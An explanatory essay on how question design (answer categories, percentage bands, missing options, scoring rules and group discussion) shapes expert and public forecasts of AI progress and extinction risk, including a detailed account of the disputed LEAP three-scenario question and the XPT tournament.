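US agencies typically value saving a life at a little over $10 million. With a limit of $10 million per life, the programme is worth buying if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 800,000. Its cost per life saved is far below that limit if the chance is 5%, and nearly 20 times the limit if the chance is 1 in 15 million.

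The programme would be justified even if both groups had greatly overestimated the risk. Dividing the superforecasters' 1% by 1,000 and the experts' 6% by 10,000 gives 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 170,000, and either would still be enough. If the programme cost $1 trillion, though, the chance of extinction would have to be above 1 in 8,000 to justify the spending. The original percentages meet that threshold, but the reduced figures don't.

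Morris notes that some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a government should treat the lower figure as if it were the higher one. Pinsent objected that people probably err mostly in one direction, saying 0.001% when they mean something far smaller, so this rule would exaggerate a risk that people already overstate.

Karger suggests checking whether a decision stays the same under both the experts' and the superforecasters' figures. Clancy's analysis of science failed this check, as Rodriguez pointed out, because its results depended heavily on which group's forecasts it used. The two groups' medians for extinction differ by a factor of 6. Until someone shows experts the ten examples and asks them for odds, an analyst who relies on their percentages should also try figures a thousand times smaller.

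## The answers on offer: categories, scales and missing options

Respondents take hints from the answer options as well as from material shown beforehand, such as the ten example risks that the public saw before giving odds. Many surveys ask people to divide 100% among a set of outcomes, choose from a row of percentage bands, or use a scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The randomised evidence that such options influence answers comes almost entirely from other subjects, such as weather, share prices and television. Most comparisons available from AI surveys involve several differences at once.

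### An equal split, adjusted too little

The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who assess probabilities professionally, how large the society would be in five years. Each respondent spread 100% over five ranges, but half were given one range above 1,000 members and the other half four. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% with one range and 27% with four (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb 2005, *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*).

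People spread probability over whatever categories they see, so redrawing the categories changes the answer. This is called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every category an equal share, called the ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. With five categories, a person would start at 20% for an event covered by one category and at 80% for an event split into four.

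People who know more about a subject are less influenced by how the answer options are divided. Fox and Clemen asked MBA students how likely two share indexes were to end the year in each of four ranges. The last digit of a student's phone number determined whether one or three of those ranges covered values of 4,000 or below. For the Jakarta index, the students' median rating of their own knowledge was 0 out of 10. The median probability they gave to 4,000 or below was 25% with one range and 75% with three, as an equal split across the four ranges would give. They rated their knowledge of the NASDAQ at 7, and there the medians were 25% and 50%.

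*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgments as a mix of the person's own support for the event and an equal share for each category. For an event that takes up k of n categories, a simple version is

P = λ · k/n + (1 − λ) · b,

where b is the probability the person would give if the list had no pull, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the equal split. Each experiment gives two values of P, which is enough to solve for λ if we treat the medians as one person's answers.

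| Question | Median, one category | Median, several categories | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index, MBA students | 25% (1 of 4) | 75% (3 of 4) | 1 |
| NASDAQ, MBA students | 25% (1 of 4) | 50% (3 of 4) | 0.5 |
| Society membership, decision analysts | 12% (1 of 5) | 27% (4 of 5) | 0.25 |

Suppose an AI researcher believes there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will end in disaster, but gives a weight of 0.25, the decision analysts' λ, to an even split across the listed outcomes. If a survey lists five outcomes and one is a disaster, the researcher answers 0.25 × 1/5 + 0.75 × 5% = 8.75%. If the survey splits the disaster into "human extinction" and "permanent loss of control", two of the six outcomes are disasters, and their total rises to 0.25 × 2/6 + 0.75 × 5% = 12.1%. Splitting a good outcome instead lowers the answer for disaster from 8.75% to 7.9%.

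The list distorts small probabilities most. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.1% would answer 5.1% on the five-outcome list, about fifty times as much, and nearly all of that answer would come from the list.

The formula describes the pull toward an equal split but doesn't explain it. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* proposes that people judge a probability by bringing examples to mind, and that they start with a little built-in evidence for every category. The fewer examples they can think of, the more the built-in evidence counts. An equal split would then be a fairly sensible response to ignorance if the categories were meaningful, but in a survey they reflect only the choices of whoever wrote the question.

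Asking people to judge each possibility separately seems to raise the total estimate more than naming the possibilities in the question. Fox and Clemen asked how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would next top the *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Estimates did not rise when the question named Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford as examples, but the total did rise when people judged each school separately. Under support theory, naming the schools should have raised the estimate somewhat. Mentioning "loss of control, misuse or any other route" in one sentence of an extinction question may therefore raise the estimate less than giving each its own answer box.

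A question can also suggest categories without listing any. In a 2003 paper, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich report asking University of Chicago students for the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. The median answer was 30%. When the question asked for the chance that the week's highest temperature would fall on Sunday, the median was 15%. Both wordings describe the same event, but the first brings to mind two possibilities (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and the second brings to mind seven, one for each day.

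Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies from that paper with 603 Americans. They call the replication mostly successful, with weaker effects. The seven-day wording lowered the median for the hottest-day question from 24% to 15%. But when people were asked whether the warmest day would be a weekday, it raised the median from 60% to 71%, which is almost exactly five sevenths. So wording that brings more categories to mind doesn't always lower people's estimates.

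A question about which share would rise most showed no clear effect, and neither did a choice between a certain $10 and a bet on that share. Ding and Feldman found that 21% took the bet under one wording and 24% under the other, compared with 23% and 11% in the original study. This failure to replicate may matter for opinion polls, because ticking one answer in a list is more like choosing a bet than like dividing up 100%.

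### Five outcomes for humanity

The ESPAI has a question of exactly the kind these experiments concern. Respondents suppose that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 expert survey on progress in AI* gives the results for 2,704 people:

| Long-run impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (example given: fast-growing human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
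| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Neutral, more or less | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (example given: human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

An equal split would put 20% in every row. The figure for the neutral row is almost exactly that, and Grace and colleagues found a median of 20% for it in every subgroup they tabulated, including industry, academia, people who had thought more about the subject and people who had thought less. Respondents seem to have been drawn toward an equal split, though 20% is also a convenient round number for an outcome people don't feel strongly about.

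The answers in the bottom row limit how strong the pull can be. Under the formula, every outcome gets at least λ/5. Half of the respondents gave the worst outcome 5% or less, so their λ can't exceed 0.25. Only 64% gave both extremes some probability. The rest put zero in at least one of those rows, so the formula implies no pull for them.

Nearly all of these people also answered one of the three direct questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The general version of that question again had a median of 5%, but its mean was 16.2%, compared with 9% for the worst of the five outcomes. If anything, the five-outcome question should have the higher mean, because it assumes that HLMI arrives, while the direct question leaves room for it never arriving. "Extremely bad" is also a broader category, with extinction given only as an example.

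Partition dependence could explain this. A question about a single event suggests two categories, so people start from 50%, while the list of five starts them at 20%. Putting both means into the formula gives λ = 0.24 and an underlying belief of 5.5%. This λ is nearly the same as the decision analysts'.

The neat fit is misleading. With a λ of 0.24, nobody would answer the direct question with less than 12%, yet half of the respondents gave 5% or less. At most, a strong pull on a minority of respondents could be raising the mean. The 2022 survey is a bigger problem. It used the same five outcomes, but the mean for the worst one was 14%, less than 2 points below the 15.7% mean for the direct question. The number of categories can't explain why that gap grew to 7 points a year later. Only 149 people answered the direct question in 2022, but chance would rarely hide a gap of 7 points.

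Another explanation, which doesn't assume an equal split, is that some people write 50% on the direct question to mean "I don't know" but can't put 50% in each of five rows that must add up to 100%. This would raise the mean of the direct answers but barely change the median. That pattern fits the 2023 results but not the 2022 results.

No one has varied the number of categories in this question, so the comparison is suggestive at best. A test would show randomly assigned groups the same question with three, five or seven outcomes, or with the worst outcome split in two. It would also work for LEAP's question about three scenarios of AI progress, where respondents who start from an equal split would begin with one third on each scenario.

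The number of rows also affects totals made by adding rows together. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an earlier survey of experts, used a similar five-way scale and reported a chance of about one in three that HLMI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad". The matching ESPAI figure is 27%, the sum of the means for the two bad rows. A person with no opinion who split the probability evenly would give 40%, because two of the five rows are bad. Neither total is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because both include outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic. Most of the ESPAI's 27% comes from "on balance bad", which could describe a world with higher unemployment and worse politics.

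### Bands instead of numbers

Many questionnaires ask respondents to choose a percentage band instead of typing a number, because choosing a band is quicker and prevents non-numeric answers. Analysts usually calculate the average by treating everyone in a band as if they had given its midpoint.

The seven answer bands at the Harvard event in March 2026 began with "under 5%" and "5–20%", which the organisers counted as 2.5% and 12.5%. A researcher who would have typed 5%, the median answer in the ESPAI, would have to tick the second band and be counted as 12.5%. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.38%, the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction by AI by 2100, would be counted as 2.5%. So would someone who thinks it is 1 in 15 million, which is 375,000 times lower, so the average can never fall below 2.5%.

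Using midpoints also assumes that answers are spread evenly through each band. When people type their own numbers, they prefer 5, 10 and 20, so a band that runs from 5% to 20% probably holds more people near the bottom than near the top. Reporting the share of people in each band avoids the problem. Adding bands at the low end, such as "under 0.1%" and "0.1% to 1%", also avoids it, although each extra band suggests to respondents that such answers are reasonable.

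In 1985 the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed how strong that kind of hint can be. They asked German adults how much television they watched a day. One group's list of answers ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and 16% chose the last answer. The other group's list began at "up to two and a half hours", and 38% reported watching more than two and a half hours. Schwarz argued that people assume the middle of a list describes the typical person and place themselves around it.

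Answer bands hint at what is typical. That hint should affect answers about AI risk more than answers about how people spend their evenings, because people know much less about the end of civilisation. If five of seven bands lie above 20%, as they did at Harvard, someone who feels "a bit less worried than most" might well choose the band just below the middle, 20–40%. This is an extrapolation, because nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to answer the same question about AI risk with either bands or an empty box.

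Bands of years would cause the same problem for timelines. Suppose people who know as little about AGI as the MBA students knew about Jakarta divide 100% among "before 2030", "the 2030s", "the 2040s" and "2050 or later". They will give AGI before 2050 a 75% chance. If the list is "before 2050", "the 2050s", "the 2060s" and "2070 or later", they will give AGI before 2050 a 25% chance.

Wide bands also hide changes of opinion. ESPAI respondents judged how likely it was that the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development, is broadly correct. The median answer fell in the "41–60%" band in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the underlying opinion could have shifted by nearly 20 points within that band. In this case the stability is probably real, because answers to related questions that let respondents give their own number barely changed either. For example, the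 median estimate of the chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI was 20% in all three surveys.

### Words for chances, words for worry

Surveys that avoid numbers rely on people sharing a meaning for words. "Unlikely" means 10–40% in the ESPAI's questions about future AI systems and 5–20% on the Harvard scale, while in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports it covers anything up to 33%. Printing the range next to the word, as both AI surveys did, removes most of the confusion for respondents, but people who read a headline saying experts think something is "unlikely" don't see the range.

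Answers about concern are harder to interpret, because they mix how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought that AI spreading false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern over the next thirty years, and 73% thought the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues point out that their data can't separate likelihood from severity. Someone can be extremely concerned about deepfakes because they are certain to happen, and about engineered viruses because even a 2% chance of one is horrifying, so a level of concern can't be converted into a probability.

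Even the numbers on a rating scale affect people's answers. In a 1991 experiment, Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how successful they had been in life, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a point from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent points, from −5 to 0, apparently because respondents took negative numbers to mean failure and low positive numbers to mean only a lack of success. A scale for AI's effect on society could easily have the same problem. LEAP's scale for the impact of AI avoids some of it by tying its numbers to earlier technologies.

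### Midpoints, "don't know" and answers nobody listed

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many split-sample experiments in American surveys in the 1970s, and their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* remains the standard source on missing options. When they added a middle position to a question, the share of people choosing it typically rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, but the balance between the two sides usually changed little.

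Two American polls from spring 2025 show how offering a middle answer could change the share of people who say AI is harmful. In April, Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, without offering a middle answer, and 44% said more harm and 38% more good. In May, Gallup and Bentley University let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 57% did. Another 31% said it does more harm than good, which leaves about 12% for more good than harm.

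The midpoint can't explain the whole difference. Among people who took a side, 72% chose harm in the Gallup poll and 54% in the Quinnipiac poll. Schuman and Presser's results suggest that a middle option alone would have left those shares much closer. The two questions also concern different things, since someone may find AI useful at home and bad for the country.

A middle answer can also mean several things. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 10% were more excited, and 38% were equally concerned and excited. That last group could include people with strong feelings both ways and people who hardly care. Adding a "no opinion" option would separate out some of those who hardly care.

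Without a "don't know" option, people tend to produce an opinion. Schuman and Presser asked about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, which almost no one could have heard of. About 30% of respondents favoured or opposed it when the interviewer didn't mention having no opinion as a possibility, compared with about 10% when the interviewer did. Questions about whether AI will cause extinction, or when it will overtake people at every task, are less obscure but no easier to answer with knowledge. A "don't know" option would probably remove many of the 50% answers and lower the mean. It would also shrink the sample and might remove the most honest people, and it hasn't been tested on these questions.

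Some respondents give an answer that the question doesn't offer. A few ESPAI respondents wrote "never" or "infinity" when asked in how many years HLMI or some other milestone would reach a given probability. Grace and colleagues recorded these answers as 100,000,000 years and report that the exact figure made no difference to the analysis.

A list of risks reminds people of the risks on it and makes them less likely to mention others. Schuman and Presser asked people what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When given a list, 62% chose "to think for themselves", but when people had to answer in their own words, only 5% gave a similar answer. The survey team chose all eleven of the worrying scenarios in the ESPAI, and more than 30% of respondents rated each one as at least a substantial concern. Without the list, respondents might rarely have mentioned some of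 the eleven, and might have raised others that the team left out.

Schuman and Presser also found that the order of the options sometimes affects answers, and that when interviewers read the options aloud, the last one can be chosen more often. On a screen, the first ones tend to be chosen more often instead. The ESPAI's five outcomes are usually shown with "extremely good" at the top, and there seems to be no published comparison with the reverse order.

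The number of options for restraint can't be the main reason the 2026 polls on the speed of AI differ, so partition dependence explains at most part of the spread. AP-NORC offered one such option, "too fast", while CBS News and Quinnipiac each had separate options for slowing down and stopping. "Too fast" drew more people than those two options combined did in the CBS News poll, but fewer than they did in Quinnipiac's.

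## A disputed case: the three-scenario question in the LEAP survey

In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, LEAP gave its panelists three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute published the results that November, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the panelists had not given that probability. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, and the pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, explained the error, and the institute changed its text within a month. Bouchard also objected to the descriptions because even the slowest includes substantial progress.

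### Three futures to choose from

The table shows part of each description. The full versions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* take up about two pages.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but few new solutions to hard problems | Autonomous labs with human assistants make quick improvements, such as better solar cells | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
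| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better than AI |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that need only normal editing | Novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Home robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

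The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if an AI system is roughly as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a professional's salary for the same time.

Respondents then forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of progress. The institute plans to ask the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030 which scenario fits best, and to compare the answers with the forecasts. On average, the experts expected 23% of panelists to choose rapid and 28% to choose slow, leaving about half for moderate.

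### Is "slow" slow enough?

The survey had no scenario for someone who expected AI to stall in 2025. The closest was the slow scenario, which included AI-generated three-minute songs as good as a major record label's and robots that load dishwashers. Bouchard thinks this could pull answers upward through anchoring. The label "slow" suggests that the survey's designers see this much progress as the minimum, so "moderate" looks like the sensible middle and a stall hardly seems worth considering. Bouchard argues that the minimum was too high because forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, predict reliable general household robots in mid-2032, while the slow scenario has somewhat less capable robots arriving by the end of 2030.

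Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied in the discussion under Bouchard's post that panelists only had to choose the best match, so a person who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes can still choose it. More scenarios would also have made the survey longer, and tired respondents give worse answers. The team had tested versions that included a section on current capabilities, but decided on a short list. Some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, which Toby Crisford, another participant in the discussion, found hard to believe.

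Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added two arguments. First, the experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, so most of them apparently did not find it wildly ambitious as a minimum. Second, if the choice of scenarios had a large effect, the answers should conflict with those to LEAP's other questions, many of which allow for very little progress.

Tereick's argument from the 28% fails. As Bouchard replied, if 95% had gone to the slow scenario, a defender could also have argued that the options hadn't misled the panelists. Results from a single version can't show what another version would have produced. Finding out would take a split-sample experiment, perhaps with a fourth scenario in which AI barely improves on 2025. Murphy's point about the best match has a similar weakness, because it concerns how a careful respondent should use the list, and anchoring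 can affect careful people too.

The other argument, that a mismatch should show up elsewhere, is better, and LEAP has since come close to testing it. In spring 2026, the panelists forecast results on a benchmark from METR, a research group that measures the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours. That is more than in the slow scenario, where AI can do half of eight-hour jobs, but far less than in the moderate scenario, where it can do nearly all jobs of up to five days. Yet about two months earlier, the panel's experts had given the moderate scenario a median probability of about 50% and the slow one about 24%.

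So the experts' forecast for software was nearer to the "slow" scenario when they were not choosing from a list of scenarios. This is only suggestive, because METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, and someone might choose the moderate scenario for what it says about novels and robot taxis rather than software.

Progress in 2026 has made Bouchard's view of the slow scenario look too pessimistic. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard put the chance of AI reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. In August 2025 the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about two and a quarter hours, with a 50% success rate. In May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model completed tasks of just over three hours 80% of the time, and by December the strongest models often finished tasks of a day or more. AI now meets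 or nearly meets the software part of the slow scenario, four years early. The household robots are the least certain part of the scenario.

Even so, the missing option may have mattered in 2025. Whether the answer options shifted responses toward faster progress depends on what the panelists believed when they answered, and some of them presumably expected a stall. If the institute asked the same question today, the slow scenario would roughly describe the present, at least for software, so people who expect AI to stop improving would probably have to choose between "slow" and "moderate" according to how much weight they gave to robots.

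### Predicting votes instead of progress

The institute's first text confused three questions that sound alike:

- How likely is rapid progress by the end of 2030?
- How likely is it that more panelists will choose "rapid" than any other scenario?
- What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"?

The panelists answered the question about the percentage. The report's main text presented the result as if they had answered the question about rapid progress itself, and a footnote described something like the question about which scenario would win. Bouchard compares this to confusing a candidate's share of the vote with their chance of winning. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote may imply an 80% or 90% chance of winning, but it doesn't imply a 55% chance.

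To show how far apart the answers can be, titotal imagines an expert who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't, because people read the scenarios differently and some are too easily impressed.

This expert doesn't expect a vote share of 23% in any future. The share will be either 90% or 20%, so the best single answer depends on how the institute scores it. According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error, meaning the square of the gap between the forecast and the actual share. The answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities:

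0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36.1%.

If the score were simply the size of the gap, the best answer would be 20%. Raising the answer from 20% to 21% would make the gap one point bigger in 77% of cases and one point smaller in 23%, so it would increase the average gap. The same is true of each further one-point increase up to 90%.

| What the expert answers | Best answer |
|---|---|
| Chance of rapid progress | 23% |
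| Chance that "rapid" gets the most votes | 23% |
| Share choosing "rapid", scored by squared error | 36% |
| Share choosing "rapid", scored by absolute error | 20% |

In this example, the chance that "rapid" gets the most votes equals the chance of rapid progress because the expert is sure that "rapid" will win if progress is rapid and lose otherwise. An expert who thought the panel had a 10% chance of getting it wrong in either case would instead put the chance that "rapid" wins at 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 28%.

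The same sum also works backwards. If all the experts expected a share a for "rapid" in a world of rapid progress and a share b in any other, an average forecast of s would imply an average belief in rapid progress of

p = (s − b) / (a − b).

With s = 23%, a = 90% and b = 20%, the experts would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If they thought that just 60% would recognise rapid progress and 10% would see it where it hadn't happened, they would give it a 26% chance. Both sets of assumptions about the panel are believable, and we can't tell from the 23% which is right.

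Murphy's remark about the slow scenario makes this worse. If some panelists in 2025 thought AI had already reached that scenario and others thought it was years away, the panel will probably be divided in 2030 too, whatever happens. The more divided the panel is, the less a forecast of its votes shows about the chance of each outcome.

Some panelists also misread the question. David Mathers, one of LEAP's forecasters, thought it asked for the chance that each scenario would win the vote, and later called his misreading decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. The mistake is easy to make, since the question is three and a half pages long and the instructions at the start are never repeated. Other panelists may have given their own probability of rapid progress. The published 23% is therefore an average of answers to at least two different questions, in unknown proportions.

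### Why anyone would ask about votes

No one will be able to look up in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", so the institute could not score a direct forecast of it. It can score a forecast of how people will vote, because it can count the votes. The institute scores LEAP forecasts to learn, over several years, which groups are accurate, and to reward accuracy, which gives people a reason to think hard.

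Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, also argued that asking people about others separates their own bias from their judgment of the panel. Karger's example is Bob, who will stubbornly choose "rapid" whatever happens, so his vote carries no information, but his forecast of everyone else's votes might.

titotal replied that one question can't separate the two. Suppose two panelists both answer 50%. One may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognise it. The other may think that half the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens. Their answers are the same, although their views of AI have nothing in common.

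Other methods also reward people for predicting their peers. In reciprocal scoring, researchers put forecasters into separate groups and reward each group for predicting the other's forecast. Neither group can see the other's discussion, so the evidence is usually the best guide to what other careful people will conclude. One weakness is that a forecaster who notices something the others have missed gains nothing by reporting it. The XPT used a related approach when its participants predicted one another's answers.

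In Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, each person gives their own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. People earn a bonus for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If 35% of a panel choose "rapid" but the group had predicted 25%, everyone who chose it earns a bonus of log(35/25), about 0.34 in natural logarithms. Under certain assumptions, telling the truth is the best strategy. People tend to think their own view is more common than others believe it is, so an honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than predicted.

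LEAP's question asked panelists only for the prediction, not for their own view. titotal suggests asking three questions: the chance of each scenario, the chance that the panel will mostly choose it, and the share of the panel that would agree if it did happen. The institute could score the two questions about the panel, and the first question would give readers the direct opinion that most of them want. Three questions take longer to answer, and titotal accepts that the institute could drop one of the two about the panel.

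### What the institute changed

By early December 2025 the institute had revised the report to say that the average expert expects "23% of LEAP panelists" to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The institute made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, which had also presented the figures as chances. The technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the new wording for both the 23% and the 28% that month.

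The institute kept the result, and Karger maintained that the error had no large effect on the report's findings. That is fair because the report has five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and the finding that experts expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies also draws on other questions. But most people who cite a long report take one number from it, and titotal expected this one to be a likely choice.

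The Forecasting Research Institute changed its approach for the AGI question in LEAP's eighth wave, asking for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. It still used the three scenarios. In the eighth wave it also asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, and in the ninth, on catastrophic risks, it asked for some forecasts that assumed a particular scenario, according to its summary of that wave.

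### The same scenarios in another survey

The institute also used the scenarios in a separate survey, which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe. From October 2025 to the end of February 2026, economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast growth, employment and inequality under each scenario. LEAP's February 2026 wave included a shortened version of the questionnaire, so two sets of experts judged the same three scenarios at about the same time. The median answers for the rapid scenario were:

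| Group | LEAP, February 2026 | Economic-effects survey |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 10% |
| AI experts | 23% | 15% |
| All experts | 20% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 10% |
| Public | 20% | 19% |

Karger and colleagues suggest that differences in the samples and the timing could explain the gap. Economists made up 57% of the experts in their survey and 23% in LEAP. But the median answer among economists was also twice as high in LEAP as in their survey, so the mix of professions explains little. The kind of economist may explain more, since LEAP recruited leading economists of AI, while their survey also included specialists in growth and prominent economists from any field.

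Timing could matter because LEAP's answers came at the end of the other survey's five months. In LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, AI's benchmark results had already outrun most forecasters' near-term expectations, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported, so people may have become more optimistic over the winter. LEAP's own figures give this little support. Its experts' average for the rapid scenario was 23% in summer 2025, and their median the following February was 20%. (A mean and a median are not strictly comparable, and the membership had changed somewhat.)

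The wording may also be a cause. The economic-effects survey asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice, and told respondents to account for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts. LEAP's first wave had asked for a share of votes instead. A shortened questionnaire would normally keep the original's wording, so the February wave probably asked for a probability too.

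The February answers look more like vote shares, though. Even a scenario unlikely to win usually gets some votes, so forecasts of vote shares should bunch together, while forecasts of a chance can be close to 0% or 100%. The middle half of LEAP's experts gave the slow scenario between about 12% and 31%, whereas the middle half in the other survey gave it 18% to 60%. Among the public, the ranges were 20% to 35% in LEAP and 20% to 60% in the other survey. Perhaps many panelists remembered the summer's question and answered it again despite the new wording.

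Before answering, people in the economic-effects survey also saw LEAP's earlier averages of about 30% for the slow scenario, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. Seeing those averages should have pulled their answers for the rapid scenario towards 22%, but their median was 10%. The gap between the surveys might have been wider if they hadn't seen them.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since dropped a qualifier again in its summaries. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, its post about the survey, reports that economists assign a 14% chance to the rapid scenario "materializing". The 14% is the economists' average estimate of the chance that a panel will mostly choose "rapid" as the best match. This omission matters much less than the first mistake, because a large panel's most common choice should usually follow what actually happened. The post's wording still leaves out the possibility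 that "rapid" is merely the nearest of three descriptions.

In their November 2025 discussion, Bouchard cited the drop in the public's estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million. Murphy replied that this was mainly a problem with measuring very small probabilities, but agreed that wording matters and promised that LEAP would test framing and share the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the eighth wave, about six months later, reports no such tests.

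The institute could settle the main question about the votes by asking a randomly chosen half of its experts for the chance that each scenario wins and the other half for the share of votes it receives. With about 230 experts, as in February, and a similar spread of answers, a gap of more than about 4 percentage points between the two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. The gap in titotal's example is 13 points.

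## Answering alone, in teams and after discussion

LEAP panelists answer by themselves, even when they forecast how the rest of the panel will vote, and ESPAI respondents never see one another's answers. Other exercises on AI risk have included discussion. The XPT's online teams talked for months, and a group of forecasters, some worried about AI risk and some not, talked for eight weeks. At the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience took surveys before and after listening to about an hour of discussion.

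Discussion can improve estimates by spreading information. Someone who knows how laboratories screen DNA orders and someone who knows how AI agents fail each have part of the evidence, and both should adjust after hearing the other. But people also adjust because it is uncomfortable to be the only one at 40% when everyone else has written 1%, and they drift toward the first number anyone mentions. If there is a prize for persuading others, they may focus on winning the argument and neglect the accuracy of their own estimate.

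Most of these influences bring answers closer together, so agreement doesn't show that a group has learned anything. Suppose three people guess the age of a 300-year-old church tower. They say 200, 400 and 600 years, then talk and all settle on the average, 400. Their average error falls from about 167 years to 100, but the group's average guess is still 100 years too high, and now nobody can tell from their answers how unsure they were.

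For any set of guesses x₁ to xₙ with average x̄ and true value T,

(x̄ − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

The left side is the group's squared error, and the last term is the spread of the guesses. If discussion shrinks the spread without changing the average guess, individuals get closer to the truth on average, but the group's error stays the same. For extinction by 2100, T is unknown, so researchers can only measure whether the median and the spread change.

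### The tournament, stage by stage

*Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the XPT's recruitment notice, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks. It offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 500 people applied. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger described the four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
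2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the tournament's fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters worked together and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

Only about a third of the experts specialised in AI, so in the second stage an AI researcher probably discussed AI mostly with people who study pandemics, nuclear weapons or the climate.

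Participants also wrote down their reasons at every stage, producing more than five million words. The organisers paid cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. In their 2022 proposal for such tournaments, Karger and colleagues had argued that a bare probability persuades few people and that policymakers want to know what the numbers mean. The organisers also set money aside to reward accurate short-range forecasts in 2024 and 2030.

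At the first stage, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 6% among the AI experts and 0.5% among the superforecasters. At the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the ratio between the medians fell by only about a third, from 12 to about 8.

The superforecasters' median estimate fell by a quarter, although mutual persuasion should have raised it. The experts' median also fell, which suggests that something affected both groups. Karger thought it might be the news, because people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time. The experts' change is statistically significant by the usual threshold, but Karger put little weight on that and called persuasion "largely a wash".

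According to a reader's comment under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which cites the tournament report, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Karger called this a big problem for measuring changes of belief, because those who left might have changed their minds had they stayed.

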